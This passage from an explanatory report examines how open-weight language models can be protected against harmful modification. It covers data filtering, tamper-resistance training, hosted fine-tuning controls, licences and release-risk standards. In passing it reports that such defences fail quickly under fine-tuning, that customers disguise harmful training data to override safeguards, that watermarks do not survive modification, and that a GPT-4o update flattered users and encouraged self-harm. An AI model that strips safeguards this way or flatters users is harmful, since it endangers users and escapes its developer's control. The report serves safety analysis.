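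### Which abilities can filtering remove?

Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. It works less well for general behaviour, such as producing insults or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such behaviour needs no particular facts, so a model can pick it up from almost any text. They also tested models from another group that had filtered out toxic and harmful text, and the filtered versions were not consistently harder to change.

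Tse and colleagues call filtering training data one of the most durable defences available, though part of their evidence comes from another group's work. Bengio and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* for their claim that filtering can prevent harmful retraining ten times as effectively as later defences, so this isn't a separate result. Casper and colleagues, however, report that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They add that model makers rarely publish how much text they removed, which makes it hard to see why one filter works and another doesn't.

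The experiments in *Deep Ignorance* used small models that were weaker than others of their size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers some reassurance about larger models, because the effect of its filtering grew with scale. Its method removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, and it still worked when the labels marking which tokens to remove contained mistakes.

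In some fields, removing harmful knowledge may be impossible without losing useful knowledge. A model that knows nothing about breaking into computers, for example, will also be poor at defending them. The developer must also decide before pretraining what to remove, and may not discover a mistake until the run is over. Correcting it could mean paying for pretraining again.

### Training a model to resist modification

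Researchers have also tried to protect models after pretraining. Unlearning methods train a model to lose its knowledge of a subject. Other methods simulate modifications to the model during training and adjust it until those modifications no longer work.

Designers often report that these defences withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues report much weaker results from independent tests, in which most defences failed within dozens of training steps and the best lasted several hundred. Those tests included defences made specifically to resist modification. A step usually covers several examples, so the gap between the designers' figures and the independent ones is smaller than it looks.

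A defence can look stronger than it is. Designers usually prepare a model for a narrow range of modifications, and it may be defenceless against others. Test results can also depend on small details, so a failed attempt to change the model may only mean that the tester chose poor settings. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that unlearning often hides knowledge instead of removing it, which would explain why the knowledge returns so easily. Defences that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent, including for legitimate users.

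Casper and colleagues estimate that several thousand steps of training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Even a defence that forces people to use ten times as much GPU time might therefore add little to the total cost, unless it also forces them to find better data.

Few developers say they use such training. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded language model families from 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, though sometimes only in later stages of training, and none mentioned training the model to resist modification. Developers may use methods they don't report. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that companies that publish weights should invest in built-in safeguards, but describes current methods as early-stage and technically demanding.

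### Keeping changes on the developer's own machines

Besides screening examples and withdrawing trained models, a hosted fine-tuning provider can check who its customers are and monitor what they do. It can also correct its own mistakes. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI couldn't have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month.

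Screening can still fail. Customers can disguise harmful training data, and Casper and colleagues consider detecting this an open problem. Tse and colleagues note that customers have also used fine-tuning services to override the safeguards of closed models. But the provider can at least learn from a failure and close the account, which it can't do for a model on someone else's computer.

How much this control hinders a change depends on who has the weights. If a provider of a closed model turns a customer away, the customer can't train that model anywhere else. If the weights are public, the customer can rent a GPU instead, and for a small project the difference in price may be only a dollar or so. Once a customer exports an adapter, as Tinker allows, the provider can no longer monitor its use.

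A developer can also use hosted access as a trial period before publishing the weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026 because of concerns about harmful uses. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then opened access more widely, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This account comes from the framework that Z.ai helped write, so the company is describing its own release.

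Casper and colleagues point out that a developer usually shouldn't restrict the training data during such a trial. Strict rules would give people a reason to hide what they are doing, and the developer wants to see how they will use the model once it is open. The trial can therefore reveal a reason not to publish, but it gives the developer no control over the weights after release.

### What a licence can do

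The licence for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released with the weights in July 2026, mostly restricts who can make money from the model. According to The Indian Express, it has two main conditions:

- A company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million a year. This includes services that let customers fine-tune a model.
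- A company must display the name "Kimi K3" in any commercial product that uses the model if it has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month.

Companies are exempt from both conditions if they use K3 only internally or get it through Moonshot or its certified partners. Offering a product that merely includes K3 as a feature doesn't count as selling access to the model.

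Kimi's licence terms have become stricter. The Kimi K2 licence, quoted by Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, added only the display requirement to a standard permissive licence. According to Interconnected, the new $20 million threshold is so low that almost every cloud platform reselling models already exceeds it. Meta's Llama licence, by comparison, requires a separate agreement only above 700 million monthly users.

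These terms can bring Moonshot revenue, because a large cloud company is easy to identify and could lose a lot in court. They don't prevent anyone from changing the model. A bank that retrains K3 for its own staff owes Moonshot nothing, and a person who wants to misuse the model privately is unlikely to be deterred by a contract. The licence may add a fee for a fine-tuning service or limit which models the service can offer, but changing a model still takes the same GPU time and data.

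Licences can also forbid particular uses, but Tse and colleagues cite research showing that these restrictions often disappear when someone modifies a model and uploads the new version, so the next user may never see them. To enforce the restrictions, the developer has to recognise its own model under another name. Some developers could embed a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights or the output, but Casper and colleagues report that common modifications can make current watermarks undetectable. Other methods compare two models' weights to judge whether one was derived from the other. Comparing a single pair takes little compute, but checking every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons.

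### Holding back the base model or the strongest model

Developers can release only the finished assistant, without the base model, as Alibaba did with the largest of its Qwen 3 models. This inconveniences outsiders who want to do all the post-training themselves, but it does little to prevent unwanted changes, because the assistant's weights still contain most of what the model learned in pretraining.

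Withholding the strongest model is far more effective. Outsiders can't retrain weights they don't have, whatever their budget. OpenAI took this approach in 2025, when it published gpt-oss but kept its stronger models closed.

Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent tests. Keeping a model closed may therefore only delay when people can modify an equally capable one. Competitors may also imitate a closed model by distilling its answers, as the US government accused Moonshot of doing. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a closed model by the end of 2025, but warned that current security may not stop the most capable attackers.

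A developer might one day be able to withhold only part of a model. Tse and colleagues describe research on confining chosen abilities to separate modules during pretraining, so the developer can leave those modules out of the public version. Researchers have so far shown this only on a small scale.

### Judging a release by its worst case

Tse and colleagues argue that developers should assess an open model by what a well-resourced group could turn it into, because developers can't control changes after release. An assessment can give a closed model credit for its safeguards because the provider can keep them running, but others may remove an open model's safeguards within days. An ability that is acceptable in a closed model can therefore be too dangerous to release in an open one. This difference matters more for larger models, since Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between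 a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards grows with size.

OpenAI made such an assessment before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The trained model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level in both fields. These results contributed to the decision to publish the weights. Among the ten language model families that Casper and colleagues surveyed, gpt-oss was the only one with a published test of this kind.

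A test like this shows only what one team managed to extract with its own data, time and methods, so it can't prove that a model is safe. Tse and colleagues say it gives an upper bound on what others could extract, but someone may do better later, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since it wanted to release gpt-oss.

### Judging a release by what it adds

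*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes assessing marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing technology. If a model gives a criminal nothing beyond what a search engine or an older open model provides, withholding it prevents little harm but loses the benefits of openness, which Kapoor and colleagues identify as innovation, competition, transparency and a wider distribution of power.

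Many of the projects described so far, from the hospital's report labelling to the Estonian adapters, depended on open weights. Independent researchers can also use the weights to look for flaws the developer missed. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept.

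Marginal risk is hard to measure, though. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was not enough to estimate it for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They think researchers often disagree because they study different parts of the problem and start from different assumptions. Two years later, Casper and colleagues still thought it was unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

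A closed model's provider can block users and fix faults, so the model is less available to someone with bad intentions than an open model that can do the same things. A developer therefore can't show that its open model adds no risk just by pointing to a closed model with the same capabilities.

Small increases in risk can also accumulate, as Bengio and colleagues warn. If each of ten releases raises a certain risk by 5% over the level before it, each increase looks minor, but together they raise the risk by 63%. A developer who uses this standard would therefore also need to compare new models with a fixed starting point.

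The two standards often lead to the same decision. Wallace and colleagues applied both to gpt-oss and found that the retrained model might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models but didn't substantially advance them. The standards conflict when a model would be dangerous once modified but similar ones are already public, because considering only the worst case favors withholding the model, while considering only marginal risk favors releasing it.

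Tse and colleagues try to combine the two. They would suspend the release of a model that crosses a fixed danger threshold, and otherwise base the amount of testing on how the model compares with the best closed models. For cases in between, they suggest giving approved users access before, or instead of, publishing the weights. That would allow some outside scrutiny, but a hospital that needs to run the model on its own machines would benefit only if the developer approved it to download the weights.
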